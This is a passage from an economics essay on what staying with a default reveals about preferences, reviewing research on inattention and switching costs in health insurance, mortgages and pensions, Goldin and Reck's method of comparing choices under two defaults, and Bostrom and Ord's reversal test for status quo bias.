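In the first row, every customer who stayed had compared the options and either liked her current one best or found the improvement too small to be worth the trouble. In the last row, nobody who stayed had compared the options, and switching might be quite easy. A researcher can't tell these two cases apart from one year's switching rate.

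The difference affects how strongly staying indicates contentment. A customer with no alternative worth switching to always stays, while a customer who has one stays only if she doesn't look, which happens with probability 1 − *a*. Staying is therefore 1/(1 − *a*) times as likely for the first customer as for the second. If *a* is 10 percent, the ratio is 1.1, so staying is almost no evidence of contentment. If *a* is 32 percent, the ratio is about 1.5.

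To estimate *a* and *s* separately, economists need something that affects one and not the other. A reminder can make people look without making it easier to switch. New customers have no existing arrangement, so they have to look. A price rise may prompt a customer to look, but other suppliers' prices can influence her only once she does. Comparing similar people who were given different defaults also helps, because it shows who will act to leave each one.

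### Health insurance

*Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (LSE, 2014), the economist Ben Handel's summary of his own research, compares new and existing employees at a workplace where the premium for comprehensive health insurance went up. Employees who joined that year chose a plan at the new prices. Many who had joined a year earlier already had comprehensive insurance and would keep it by default. The two groups had about 1,500 employees each and were almost identical demographically, but the newer employees were much less likely to choose the comprehensive plan.

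If the earlier group had stayed because they preferred their plan, the newer group should have wanted it about as often. Using a model that also accounted for employees' health and dislike of risk, Handel estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year.

This comparison is good evidence of inertia, but it doesn't show what causes it. Handel's model treats inertia as a single switching cost, as if every employee compared the plans each year. Employees who never opened the enrollment material raise the estimate, and so do employees who spent an evening on it and gave up. The estimate therefore doesn't show that the average employee found changing plans as unpleasant as losing $2,000.

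Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2019) separated the two causes in *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*. Medicare Part D is subsidized prescription drug insurance that private companies sell to older Americans. Members could choose among about 50 plans and switch once a year without a fee, and those who did nothing usually stayed in the same plan. The economists studied the choices that a sample of 100,000 people aged 65 or over made for 2008 to 2010. Only a little over 10 percent of those with a default plan switched each year, although those who did saved an average of $180 a year, judging by the drugs they were already taking.

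About 3 percent of the people in the data had no default, nearly all because they were new to the program. These people had to choose, so the economists used their decisions to help estimate how people value premiums, drug costs and other features when they are paying attention. To do this, the economists had to assume that new and existing members of similar ability want similar things.

The economists also assumed that some events make people look at other plans without affecting which plan they then prefer. Each fall, insurers must send members a letter listing next year's changes. A member can see from the letter that her premium is going up, but she has to look at other plans to find out whether the new premium is high for the market.

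On these assumptions, people with a default plan had an average 32 percent chance of considering the alternatives in a given year. A $100 increase in the annual premium raised that chance by about 10 percentage points, but a change to the list of covered drugs that would cost the member $100 more raised it by only 0.9 points. A new illness that needed expensive drugs had no clear effect, even though that is when a different plan could help most. Staying after a large premium increase is therefore better evidence that a member is content than staying after an equally costly change to the list of covered drugs.

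A person's chance of looking also depends on her characteristics. Heiss and colleagues use the data to infer people's "acuity", meaning their ability and willingness to choose carefully. The typical chance of looking was about 12 percent in the tenth of people with the lowest acuity and more than 50 percent in the highest tenth. By the ratio above, a contented person in the lowest tenth is about 1.1 times as likely to stay as a discontented one, and in the highest tenth more than twice as likely.

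The average estimated switching cost was more than $1,000 when the model didn't allow for inattention and about $660 when it did, which was still more than the average annual premium of $550. When the economists let the cost vary with acuity, it was close to zero for the most careful people, but it averaged about three times the original figure in the quarter of people with the highest costs. Filling in a form can't plausibly be that unpleasant. The model's estimates are this large because these people hardly ever switch, even when they seem to be paying attention.

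The economists then simulated what would happen without switching costs and found that 28.8 percent of people would switch each year, up from 10.4 percent. Together with the 32 percent who look, this gives a rough breakdown of what 100 members do in a year:

- 68 do not look, and stay.
- 10 look and switch.
- 18 look and would switch if it cost them nothing, but stay.
- 3 look and stay because they like their plan best.

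A revealed preference analysis would treat all of the roughly 90 people who stayed like the last 3. But 3 is probably too low, because the model gives each person a separate random liking for every plan, and with about 50 plans, at least one other will nearly always rank above the current one.

Many of the 68 would have kept their plan even if they had looked. When the economists simulated a rule that made everyone pay attention, the switching rate rose only to 25.5 percent, so about three-quarters of people would still stay, some of them because of the switching cost. The simulated rule cut overspending by almost 10 percent on average, but some people switched to a more expensive plan.

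The results depend on assuming that events that make people look at other plans do not also change what they want. After a year of high drug bills, someone might both look at other plans and care more about generous coverage. When Heiss and colleagues relaxed part of this assumption, their results were very similar.

### Danish homeowners and Chilean pension savers

Observing the same household repeatedly can also help distinguish infrequent attention from a high switching cost. In *Sources of Inaction in Household Finance*, Andersen, Campbell and colleagues (2020) used Danish records from 2009 to 2017 to study refinancing, in which a household replaces its mortgage with a cheaper one when interest rates fall. Danish households can refinance even if their home is worth less than the loan or their credit has deteriorated, as long as they don't borrow more, and they can add the fees to the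 loan. So a lender's refusal or a lack of cash, which stops many Americans from refinancing, doesn't explain why some Danish households failed to do so.

A household held back only by a fixed cost would refinance as soon as the saving exceeded that cost, so it would never pass up a large saving and then refinance for a smaller one. Danish households often did. A household that rarely looks at mortgage rates should be more likely to do this, because it refinances when it happens to look, whatever the saving is at the time.

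The two explanations also predict different responses to a single, lasting fall in interest rates. If only switching costs hold households back, those who would now save enough refinance at once, and refinancing then stops. If households rarely check rates, refinancing continues for a long time as more of them notice the fall.

Andersen and colleagues estimated inattention and switching costs together and found that they affect different people. Middle-aged and wealthy households behaved as if refinancing were a large burden, which makes sense if their time is valuable. Older, poorer and less educated households were less likely to refinance at any given time, however much they could save. So a wealthy 50-year-old who passes up a modest saving may well have decided that it isn't worth an afternoon, but the same inaction by a retired person with little money is much weaker evidence of what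 that person wants.

The economists could not observe whether anyone had looked at mortgage rates, so they inferred it from the timing of refinancing. They acknowledge that other models are possible. A household that knows the rates could also refinance at irregular times if the burden of refinancing changes from month to month, perhaps because of work or illness.

The burden of switching can have more than one part. In *Switching Costs and Competition in Retirement Investment*, Luco studied 8,888 Chileans who joined the national pension system between 1988 and 2001. To change pension companies, they had to work out which was better and then meet a representative in person to complete the paperwork. Government rules kept investment returns nearly equal across companies, so savers had little reason to prefer an expensive one. Yet people who never switched paid an average of 18 percent more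 than the cheapest company would have charged them, compared with 9 percent for those who had switched at least five times. Luco used changes in people's employment to separate the burden of deciding from that of the paperwork, and estimated that deciding was 27 percent more burdensome on average.

### Why a $250 cost can keep people out of a pension

Models of pension enrollment have produced some of the highest estimates of switching costs. Choukhmane (2019), an early draft of the study discussed below, reviews two of these estimates. Stefano DellaVigna calculated that leaving the default must cost at least $1,000 to explain why people pass up their employer's contributions. Bernheim and colleagues estimated an average of about $2,000, and more than $3,000 among the 60 percent of workers who had any cost. Most people would surely fill in a pension form for much less.

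In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) estimated a switching cost of about $250, using data from over 100 American pension plans and a representative panel of British workers. The main American comparison, which Madrian and Shea also used, is between people hired in the year before automatic enrollment and people hired in the year after. At 12 months, automatic enrollment had raised participation and contributions about as much as in earlier studies. By 36 months, the gains had shrunk, and the average increase in savings was modest.

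The gains shrank because people without automatic enrollment caught up, as they partly did at two of the firms that Choi and colleagues studied. The online appendix to Choukhmane's study compares the contribution rates of people with and without automatic enrollment in plans with a 6 percent default. In the first year, the automatically enrolled had the higher rate in 44 percent of comparisons, and the others had it in 25 percent. By the third year, those shares were 26 percent and 37 percent.

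An example shows why this catching up reduces the estimated cost so much. Suppose an employee earns $40,000 and wants to save an average of 3 percent of her salary a year. Her employer matches whatever she contributes, up to 6 percent. If she contributes 3 percent for two years, she puts in $1,200 a year, or $2,400 in total, and her employer adds another $2,400. If she contributes nothing in the first year and 6 percent in the second, both totals are the same.

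Even a small burden can explain why an employee puts off joining her employer's pension, because she loses very little by waiting a little longer. The $1,200 in employer contributions she gives up over the first year therefore doesn't show that joining is at least that much trouble. Even if she has no present bias, her delay is weak evidence of how much she values the pension.

Catching up can cost more than this. An employee who wants to save 6 percent every year can't recover a missed match later, because her employer won't match anything above 6 percent. Choukhmane therefore built a model of saving over a whole working life, with realistic pension rules, taxes, job changes and borrowing, and chose the switching cost that made the model best reproduce what employees did.

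The $250 applies each time an employee changes her contribution rate. Besides filling in a form, it covers the effort of working out how much to save and of paying attention, so unlike the Medicare estimates, it does not separate inattention from switching costs. In the 2019 model it is the same for everyone, and a cost proportional to income did not fit the data.

But people seem to differ in how quickly they leave a default, as lower-paid and higher-paid staff did at the British company with the 12 percent default. *Who Is Easier to Nudge* compares lower-paid and higher-paid employees at ten large companies. Among those who wanted a contribution rate other than the default, the lower-paid were 10 percentage points more likely to be at the default after two years. About two-thirds of that gap arose because lower-paid employees left the default more slowly than higher-paid employees who wanted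 the same rate. At two firms that changed their default, lower-paid employees were also more likely to change their target rate to match the new default. If the default changes what people want, a model with fixed preferences will attribute some of that change to switching costs.

Choukhmane tested the switching-cost explanation on 101 plans that already had automatic enrollment and raised the default rate. Participation fell by about 1.7 percentage points when the default went up by 3 percent of salary, and by 2.9 points when it went up by 4. A switching cost predicts this drop because someone who would rather not save may put up with contributing 2 percent of her pay, but not 6 percent, and once she goes to the trouble of switching, she can stop contributing altogether. According to the 2019 draft, the main rival explanations, such as people treating the default as a reference point, predict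 higher participation. Staying at a high default is therefore better evidence that a person wants to save than staying at a low one.

The UK introduced compulsory automatic enrollment at large employers first, so some workers moved from a firm that had enrolled them to one that did not yet have to. In the British data, these workers were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new employer's pension than people who came from firms without automatic enrollment. Choukhmane interprets this as a sign that people who have already saved more feel less need to save now.

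Some of them may instead have expected their new employer to enroll them soon. Among workers whose new employer was not due to enroll them within a year, the difference was 7.5 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Still, if the first interpretation is even partly right, whether a worker joins a pension in one job can depend on a default in the previous job, and the new employer's records would not show that default.

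### Who would choose to hold stocks

The same approach can be used for investments. In *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?*, Choukhmane and de Silva (2024, revised 2025) asked why many people hold no stocks in their pension. These people may think stocks are too risky, or they may never have changed a default that contained none. Some American employers had switched their default from a money market fund, which holds no stocks, to a fund with a substantial share of them, so the economists could compare people who joined just before and just after the change.

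Within a year, 42 percent of those who started in the money market fund had moved into stocks, while 5 percent of those who started with stocks had moved out of them. If the two groups had similar preferences, between 42 and 95 percent of people prefer to hold some stocks. These bounds do not require a full model of behavior.

The economists' estimate that 94 percent would hold stocks if nothing stood in their way requires an assumption about how people who stay differ from people who leave. The bounds are 53 percentage points apart, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. It seems unlikely that most of the people who stayed in both funds dislike stocks, since so few left the fund that had them. But some employees who are nervous about stocks may have kept them because they took the default as advice.

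Ignoring the default can greatly distort estimates of people's attitudes to risk. Economists often measure these attitudes by relative risk aversion, a number that is higher for people who would give up more to avoid uncertainty. When Choukhmane and de Silva left switching costs out of their model, they estimated this number at about 19 for employees who had to sign up for the pension themselves and about 2 for similar employees who started with stocks. When they included a cost of about $160 for changing investments, a single value of 2.5 fit both groups.

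In the same model, changing the contribution rate costs $488, nearly twice Choukhmane's $250. Both studies used records from a large American pension provider covering about 4 million workers. The economists warn that such costs depend on the setting and should not be treated as basic facts about people's preferences. Their sample also consists of people with moderate incomes and a workplace pension, so the 94 percent may not apply to people outside such plans.

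### The payoff of doing nothing

Even with perfect data on choices, a researcher has to assume part of the answer. The problem is familiar from John Rust's 1987 study of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. The study became the standard example of a dynamic choice model, in which today's decision affects tomorrow's options. Each month, the maintenance manager either kept an engine or replaced it. Rust used the timing of replacements to estimate how quickly running costs rose with mileage, relative to the cost of a new engine.

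Rust could not use those decisions to estimate the total cost of running a bus. If every bus had cost the company another $1,000 a month, whatever the age of its engine, the manager would have replaced engines at the same times. Rust therefore set the running cost of a new engine at zero and measured the running costs of older engines relative to that.

More generally, a person in situation *x* compares two values:

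value of staying = payoff of staying in *x* + expected value of what follows

value of switching = payoff of switching in *x* + expected value of what follows.

How often people switch reveals only the difference between these values. For each situation, a researcher has one observed difference and two unknown payoffs, even after assuming how much people care about the future and how their choices vary at random. Researchers usually solve this by setting the payoff of one option, often doing nothing, to zero, which economists call a normalization.

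This is harmless in a single choice, because adding the same amount to both options doesn't change which one a person prefers. It can matter a great deal when people choose repeatedly, because the payoff of doing nothing may differ between situations, and a person who does nothing may receive it for years, while one who switches gives it up.

Suppose that an employee has one chance to join a pension that is worth $10 a month to her for 100 months. She also likes having the money at hand, so staying out is worth $4 a month. Joining is a one-time burden of $500. The advantage of joining is

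100 × ($10 − $4) − $500 = $100.

A researcher who knows about the $10 but sets the payoff of staying out at zero must estimate the burden of joining at $900 to explain the same $100 advantage, since 100 × $10 − $900 = $100. Both versions fit her behavior equally well, but the researcher has counted $400 of her preference for cash as part of the burden. If staying out worried her, $900 would be too low an estimate of the burden.

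The error also affects predictions. If her employer halved the burden, joining would become $250 more attractive to her, but the researcher would predict $450. There is a separate dispute about whether switching costs should count when judging how well off people are. It is hard to settle when part of the estimated cost may be a preference for the current option.

Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring some payoffs directly. Heiss and colleagues calculated what each person's drugs would cost under every plan, so they did not have to infer those amounts from behavior. But if a member values a familiar insurer or knows how to deal with its claims department, the researchers' model counts this as a switching cost. Data on new members can't help separate the benefits of familiarity from the cost of switching, because new members have no familiar plan.

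Mortgages are easier to interpret in this respect. A Danish household that refinances gets much the same loan at a lower rate, and few people are attached to their old loan for its own sake.

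## Inferring preferences from behavior under two defaults

Models of inattention and switching costs rely on an explanation of why people keep the default, so their estimates are only as reliable as that explanation. Researchers who observe the same choice under two different defaults need far fewer assumptions. They can infer what some people prefer without knowing why others followed the default, but they learn much less about what those others prefer.

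### Choices that do not reverse

The most cautious way to use such data is to count only choices that stay the same when the default changes. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) turns this idea into a general rule. Under this rule, option *x* is better for a person than option *y* if she never picks *y* when *x* is available, whatever the default or the order of the options. If she picks *x* in some situations and *y* in others, the rule does not rank them.

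Some of the German mini-job workers started jobs under both defaults, so the rule applies to them directly. It ranks staying out above enrolling for the 63 percent who never enrolled. It gives no ranking for the 17 percent who followed the default each time, because their choices conflict.

The rule requires distinguishing what a person gets from how she comes to choose it. To do this, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the decision for her. A car's color is the same whoever chooses it, so a planner who has to give her a red or a green car can ask which she would pick. But if her employer decided about her pension, she would either have a pension or not, and there would be no form for her to ignore. The default is therefore a condition of choosing and not part of the outcome.

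Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never ranks options in a circle, with *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*. It also never ranks another available option above one the person picked. Every other rule with this second property ranks fewer pairs of options. An economist who wants to rank the two options for people who follow the default must therefore discard some of their choices or add an assumption about how they choose.

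Ignoring some choices can be reasonable. Suppose a shopper buys strawberry jam when there is only one other flavor, but buys nothing when there are thirty. The rule does not rank strawberry jam against nothing. An economist who thinks thirty flavors overwhelmed the shopper could ignore that choice and conclude that she prefers the jam. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but want economists to say openly which choices they are ignoring and why. In the German case, ignoring what the 17 percent did under the old default would rank enrolling above staying out, and ignoring what they did under the new default would do the reverse.

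### What leaving a default shows

Counting only consistent choices can still misidentify preferences if people overlook the same option every time. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, describe a supermarket that sells four products, *t*, *x*, *z* and *y*. A customer likes them in that order but visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. The store always puts *y* and *z* there when it has them. The boxes for *x* and *y* are too big to share an aisle, and *t* goes in the first aisle only if space is left.

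This customer never buys *x* when *y* is in stock, because *x* is then in the other aisle. When the store has only *x* and *y*, she buys *y*. Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore ranks *y* above *x*, although she prefers *x*.

Masatlioglu and colleagues infer her real preference from what she buys as products sell out. With all four in stock, she buys *z*. When *y* sells out, *x* moves to the first aisle and she buys *x*. When *z* sells out too, she buys *t*. The researchers assume that when a product she had not noticed sells out, she still notices the same other products. Since her purchase changed when *y* sold out, she must have noticed *y* when she bought *z*, so she prefers *z* to *y*. By the same reasoning she prefers *x* to *z*, and therefore *x* to *y*.

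Removing options doesn't help economists infer preferences when there are only two, because removing either leaves nothing to choose. They can instead assume that people always notice the default but may overlook the alternative. Someone who leaves the default must then have noticed both options and preferred the alternative, but someone who stays may not have noticed the alternative.

Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu (2016), in *Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias*, make a similar assumption but also allow the status quo to deter people from choosing some alternatives. They tested this with choices between lotteries. Participants who rejected the status quo when there were few options often chose it when there were many, as one would expect if attention were limited. In a second experiment, making a somewhat risky lottery the status quo led some people to choose a much riskier one. In their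 model, leaving the status quo still shows that a person prefers her new option to it, but she might have liked a third option better if she had started with a different status quo.

People whose behavior fits a model of limited attention may have overlooked nothing. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that many other models of choice can be rewritten as special cases of the model in *Revealed Attention*.

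### Working out who would choose the same option either way

Most records show each person under only one default, so an economist can't see which individuals would have chosen differently under the other. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, a separate project from their work on how to set defaults, show that the totals can be enough. Their method compares two groups that faced different defaults, and it rests on four assumptions:

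- The default does not change which outcome a person prefers.
- The two groups would have behaved alike if they had faced the same default.
- Anyone who would pick the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
- If the default changes someone's choice, it moves her toward the default and not away from it.

The third assumption is a weaker version of revealed preference. It treats choices as preferences only for these consistent choosers.

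Goldin and Reck illustrate the method with a company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. In their invented figures, 40 percent of customers allow this when the company must ask permission (opt-in), and 65 percent allow it when the company may use the data unless they object (opt-out). Under the four assumptions, there are three kinds of customer.

| Customer | Under opt-in | Under opt-out | Share of customers |
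|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers to share her data | Shares | Shares | 40% |
| Prefers to keep it private | Does not share | Does not share | 35% |
| Follows the default | Does not share | Shares | 25% |

The 40 percent who share under opt-in must prefer to share, and the 35 percent who object under opt-out must prefer privacy. Together these consistent choosers make up 75 percent, and the remaining 25 percent follow the default.

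To write this as a formula, let *Y(0)* be the share of people who take an option when it is not the default, and *Y(1)* the share who take it when it is. *Y(0)* is then the share who are consistent and prefer the option, and 1 − *Y(1)* is the share who are consistent and prefer the alternative. So

share of consistent choosers who prefer the option = *Y(0)* / (*Y(0)* + 1 − *Y(1)*).

For the customers, this is 0.40 / 0.75, or 53 percent.

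Goldin and Reck applied the formula to the health care and insurance company that began enrolling new employees automatically in 1998. Enrollment was 49.1 percent when employees had to sign up and 85.9 percent when they had to opt out. That means 49.1 percent would join under either default and 14.1 percent would stay out under either, so 63.2 percent were consistent choosers. Of these, 77.7 percent (0.491 / 0.632) preferred enrollment.

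The *Online Appendix* (2018) extends the method to choices with more than two options, such as how much to contribute. An economist can pick any contribution rate and ask who would contribute more than that rate under both defaults, and who would contribute that rate or less under both.

### What to assume about people who follow the default

The formula gives no information about the 36.8 percent of employees who would have followed either default. If *w* is the share of them who prefer enrollment, then

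share of all employees who prefer enrollment = 49.1% + 36.8% × *w*.

Since *w* could be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between 49.1 and 85.9 percent. The economists can't narrow this range without further assumptions, even with every employee's record under one default or the other.

People who depart from a default therefore reveal their preference, but the share who accept it is only an upper limit on the share who prefer it. If the company had never changed its default, its records would have shown only that at least 49.1 percent of employees wanted the pension. The later records alone would have shown only that at least 14.1 percent did not want it. Of the employees who did nothing under opt-in, about 28 percent (14.1 of 50.9) would also have opted out if the company had enrolled them, and the rest could have wanted either outcome.

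Some of those who accepted a default may have thought about it carefully. The *Online Appendix* describes an employee who wants a pension but believes she probably doesn't. If the company enrolls her, she looks into leaving, discovers that the plan suits her and stays. If it doesn't enroll her, she never looks into the plan. She follows the default in both cases, so her records look the same as those of someone who never considered the choice, even though she made a real decision when she was enrolled.

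To get a single figure, an economist has to say how followers differ from consistent choosers. Goldin and Reck compare several possibilities.

| Assumption about followers | Followers who prefer enrollment | All employees who prefer enrollment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| No keener on enrollment than consistent choosers | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| As keen as consistent choosers | 77.7% | 77.7% |
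| As keen as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They follow because they have little at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

(The last two estimates adjust for differences in staff before and after the change, so they don't exactly match the sum above.)

Followers probably wanted the pension less than consistent choosers did. Compared with employees earning under $20,000, those earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent choosers, and the consistent choosers among them were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrollment. Followers were therefore more common in the groups that wanted the pension less, so the estimate falls from 77.7 to 75.0 percent when Goldin and Reck match followers with similar consistent choosers.

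Matching would still give the wrong answer if followers differed from consistent choosers in ways the company did not record. For example, people may follow the default because they care little about the outcome. Goldin and Reck model this by assuming that a person acts only if her preferred option is better than the default by more than the burden of acting. Followers are then the people closest to indifference, and they should be more evenly divided than people with strong views.

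A rough calculation for the whole company shows how the model works. Suppose that the value of enrollment follows a bell curve across employees and that the burden of acting is the same for everyone. For 49.1 percent to join on their own and 14.1 percent to opt out, the average value must be 0.53 standard deviations above zero and the burden must be 0.55 standard deviations. About 70 percent of that curve lies above zero, so about 70 percent of employees would prefer enrollment. Goldin and Reck fitted a separate curve for each demographic group and got 69.2 percent.

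The *Online Appendix* shows that the estimate also depends on how much the burden of acting varies across people. If it varies a lot, those who follow the default do so mainly because acting is hard for them, and their preferences are much like everyone else's. The estimate then moves back toward the one that treats followers and consistent choosers as equally keen.

The evidence on why people stay with defaults does not settle which model is better. People are quicker to leave defaults that suit them badly, which supports the idea that stakes matter. But procrastinators may stay no matter how much they would gain by leaving, so many of the people who stayed with the default could have had a lot at stake. A figure between 69 and 75 percent seems reasonable if the four basic assumptions hold. At the financial company where new employees had to return a form, 69 percent were in the pension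 after three months, though its staff and pension plan were different.

### Making people less likely to follow the default

An economist can learn more about followers by getting some of them to choose consistently. Goldin and Reck call anything that does this without changing what people prefer a decision-quality instrument. Simpler forms or more time to decide might work. An experimenter could also make consistent choice harder, for instance by asking some participants to memorize a ten-digit number, which should make them more likely to follow the default.

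In the privacy example, the company could create such an instrument by giving a simpler form to some customers chosen at random, with half of them facing each default.

| | Ordinary form | Simpler form |
|---|---|---|
| Share their data under opt-in | 40% | 45% |
| Share their data under opt-out | 65% | 50% |
| Consistent choosers | 75% | 95% |
| Consistent choosers who prefer to share | 53% | 47% |

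The simpler form turns 20 percent of customers from followers into consistent choosers. Consistent choosers who prefer to share their data rise from 40 to 45 percent of all customers. So 25 percent of the customers who became consistent (5 out of 20) prefer to share their data.

With the ordinary form, between 40 and 65 percent of all customers might prefer to share. With the simpler form, the range narrows to 45 to 50 percent, so at least half of all customers prefer privacy. Most consistent choosers preferred sharing under the ordinary form, so an economist who assumed that followers had the same preferences as consistent choosers would have wrongly concluded that most customers prefer sharing.

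The calculation requires that the simpler form does not make anyone more likely to follow the default, and that it does not change what anyone wants. The second condition is harder to meet with advice than with a shorter form. Roshan's financial consultation for its staff in Afghanistan might have been a useful instrument if it only helped employees work out what they already wanted. If it also persuaded them to save more, their later choices would not show what they preferred before.

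Goldin and Reck had no such instrument for the pension data, though they suggest that an employer could randomly offer some staff a simpler enrollment process or financial counseling. The employer would need a large sample if the offer changed only a few people's behavior, because the calculation would then divide one small difference by another.

### How the assumptions can fail

Employees who take a default as advice may prefer different outcomes under different defaults, which breaks the first assumption. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) studied this in *Communicating through Defaults*, using two laboratory experiments and a representative survey. They found that defaults were more informative when the person setting the default and the person facing it had similar interests. How readily people accepted a default depended on this and on how good their own information was.

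Goldin and Reck doubt that advice mattered much at the insurance company. After the company began enrolling new staff at a 3 percent contribution rate, employees hired earlier did not move toward 3 percent, as they might have if they had taken the new default as advice. But these employees may never have heard about a default that did not apply to them. Madrian and Shea thought advice played a part.

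If some followers took the default as advice, the figure for consistent choosers would still be fairly reliable, since these people would have chosen the same option whatever the company seemed to recommend. The estimates for all employees would be harder to interpret, because an employee who wants whatever her employer recommends has no single preference about enrollment to count.

A default may also change how much people value an option. *Default pull*, a paper on default effects, gives the example of car insurance that includes a full right to sue. Because of loss aversion, people may value that right more if they have to give it up than if they have to ask for it. Economists can use the method only if they treat this effect as a distortion rather than a real change in preference.

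Some people may also reject an option because it is the default. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* discusses the possibility that people who notice an attempt to influence them will resist it to restore their sense of freedom. Such a person would join the pension if the company had left her out and leave it if the company had enrolled her. She would break the fourth assumption, since the formula would count her as a consistent chooser under both defaults.

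Suppose 5 percent of the company's employees were resisters like this. They would account for 5 points of the 49.1 percent who joined and 5 points of the 14.1 percent who opted out. That would leave 44.1 percent who consistently chose the pension and 9.1 percent who consistently declined it, so 83 percent of consistent choosers would prefer enrollment, rather than 77.7 percent. Resisters always pull the estimate toward one half because they add equally to both groups, so 77.7 percent is a minimum if the company had any.

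If any number of employees could be resisters, the range for all employees is much wider. In the extreme case, all 14.1 percent who opted out were resisting the default, so 14.1 percentage points of the 49.1 percent who joined under opt-in were also resisters. Only 35 percent of employees would then definitely prefer enrollment, and the true figure could be anywhere from 35 to 100 percent. This extreme seems unlikely, and Goldin and Reck found that automatic enrollment raised participation in every demographic group they examined. Each group could still include a few resisters among its many followers.

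The third assumption fails if a mistake affects people under both defaults. An employee who overvalues having money today might refuse the pension whether or not the company enrolls her by default, even though she would be better off with it. The method would count her as preferring to stay out. A bias that only makes people put off the decision is less of a problem, as long as they choose what they really want once they decide.

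Goldin and Reck estimated that most people in every group under 30 and earning less than $20,000 preferred not to enroll. That preference could be a mistake, or it could be sensible, because employees had to stay for two years to keep the company's contributions. Groups with a weaker preference for enrollment were also less likely to stay that long, and the relationship was very close. This supports the view that the preference was sensible, but it doesn't rule out a mistake, since low pay could make people both more likely to leave and more tempted by cash today.

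The second assumption, that the two groups were alike, held only roughly at the company. Employees hired after the change were somewhat younger and lower-paid than those hired before it, and had less time to act before the researchers counted them. An employee who takes a year to sign up would be counted as a follower after six months but as a consistent chooser after eighteen. Some of the people the formula classes as followers might therefore have acted if the researchers had waited longer.

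Whether someone is a follower can also depend on which default she faces. VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research, reports that low financial literacy predicted staying at a 0 percent default, while present bias predicted staying at a 3 percent default. People who want a pension but fail to join may therefore be quite different from people who do not want one but fail to leave. This makes it harder to justify any single assumption about what followers prefer.

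Opposite defaults can have equally large effects while influencing different people. De Bresser and Knoef (2025), in *Different defaults affect different groups differently*, asked Dutch survey participants whether they would keep, suspend or double their pension contributions. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share who chose it by 22 percentage points, and making a three-year doubling the default raised the share who chose doubling by about as much. The suspension default mostly influenced people with low incomes and large pension entitlements, while the doubling default mostly influenced patient people, those who do not procrastinate, and especially impulsive people.

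The German mini-job reform partly tests the whole method. Enrollment was about 6 percent under the old rule and 29 percent under the new one, so the formula predicts that 71 percent of workers would never enroll, 23 percent would follow the default and 6 percent would always enroll. Among workers who faced both defaults, 63 percent never enrolled and 17 percent followed the default. The remaining 20 percent is far more than the 6 percent predicted to always enroll. But workers who faced both defaults were not typical, and some may have changed their minds between jobs or resisted the default, so the gap doesn't show which assumption failed.

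## Whether attachment to the status quo is an error or a value

Economists who compare choices under two defaults usually assume that a person has one preference and that the default can hide it. But some people may like an arrangement better because they already have it. In a survey of Californian electricity customers, one group had very reliable service and another had much less reliable service at lower rates. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the first group, 60.2 percent preferred their own service and 5.7 percent preferred the other group's. In the second, the figures were 58.3 percent and 5.8 percent.

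In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Bostrom and Ord cite this survey as evidence of status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. If they are right, an observer should discount a household's decision to keep unreliable service. But if people can reasonably value what they already have, the decision shows a real preference, though perhaps for keeping their current service rather than for unreliable electricity.

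### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord do not treat every attachment to the status quo as a mistake. In one experiment they discuss, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then offered to swap them. About 90 percent kept what they had. The students may have grown fond of their gifts, and Bostrom and Ord accept that this need not be irrational. They are concerned with people who judge that a change would have worse consequences overall, and who judge this only because it is a change.

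Their main example is a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. Many people think the results would be bad on balance, perhaps because inequality would grow or because cleverer people would invent worse weapons. The reversal test has four steps:

1. Take a proposed change that someone thinks would make things worse, such as raising intelligence.
2. Ask that person about a change in the opposite direction, such as lowering intelligence.
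3. If they think this would also make things worse, ask them why the present level should be better than those just above and below it.
4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The test relies on there being many possible levels of intelligence, few of which can be better than all the levels around them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were one of those few.

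A pension contribution rate can also go up or down, so the same reasoning applies. At the Afghan phone company, hardly anyone chose to contribute 5 percent when it was not their default, so 5 percent was probably not the ideal rate for most of the employees who started there and stayed. But an employee who stayed may never have judged 5 percent to be better than 4 or 6. The reversal test can expose a weak reason for a judgment, but inaction alone doesn't show that a person made a judgment.

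Bostrom and Ord consider several reasons to keep the status quo, including transition costs. The metric system may be better than American units, but switching could cost the United States more than it would gain. They reply that raising intelligence would have one-time costs but lasting benefits.

Another reason to keep the status quo is risk. If a change could bring large losses and only small gains, it may be wise to avoid it even if the present level is not ideal. Bostrom and Ord answer that the unknown consequences could also be much better than expected. They imagine a tribe of early human ancestors debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could hardly have foreseen benefits such as literature, music or science.

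People may also think that we owe benefits only to those who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, we have no reason to create more intelligent people just because their lives would be better, and changing ourselves radically might amount to replacing ourselves with someone else. Bostrom and Ord point out that children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. A cleverer younger generation could also benefit existing people by finding more cures for disease.

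Someone who keeps an old plan because of transition costs or risk prefers not to switch, but she might have picked a different plan if she were choosing for the first time.

### The double reversal test

Transition costs and risks are hard to weigh without relying on intuition, which may itself favor the status quo, so Bostrom and Ord designed a second test around an imagined disaster. A chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a gene therapy that would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Most people would presumably want to use it.

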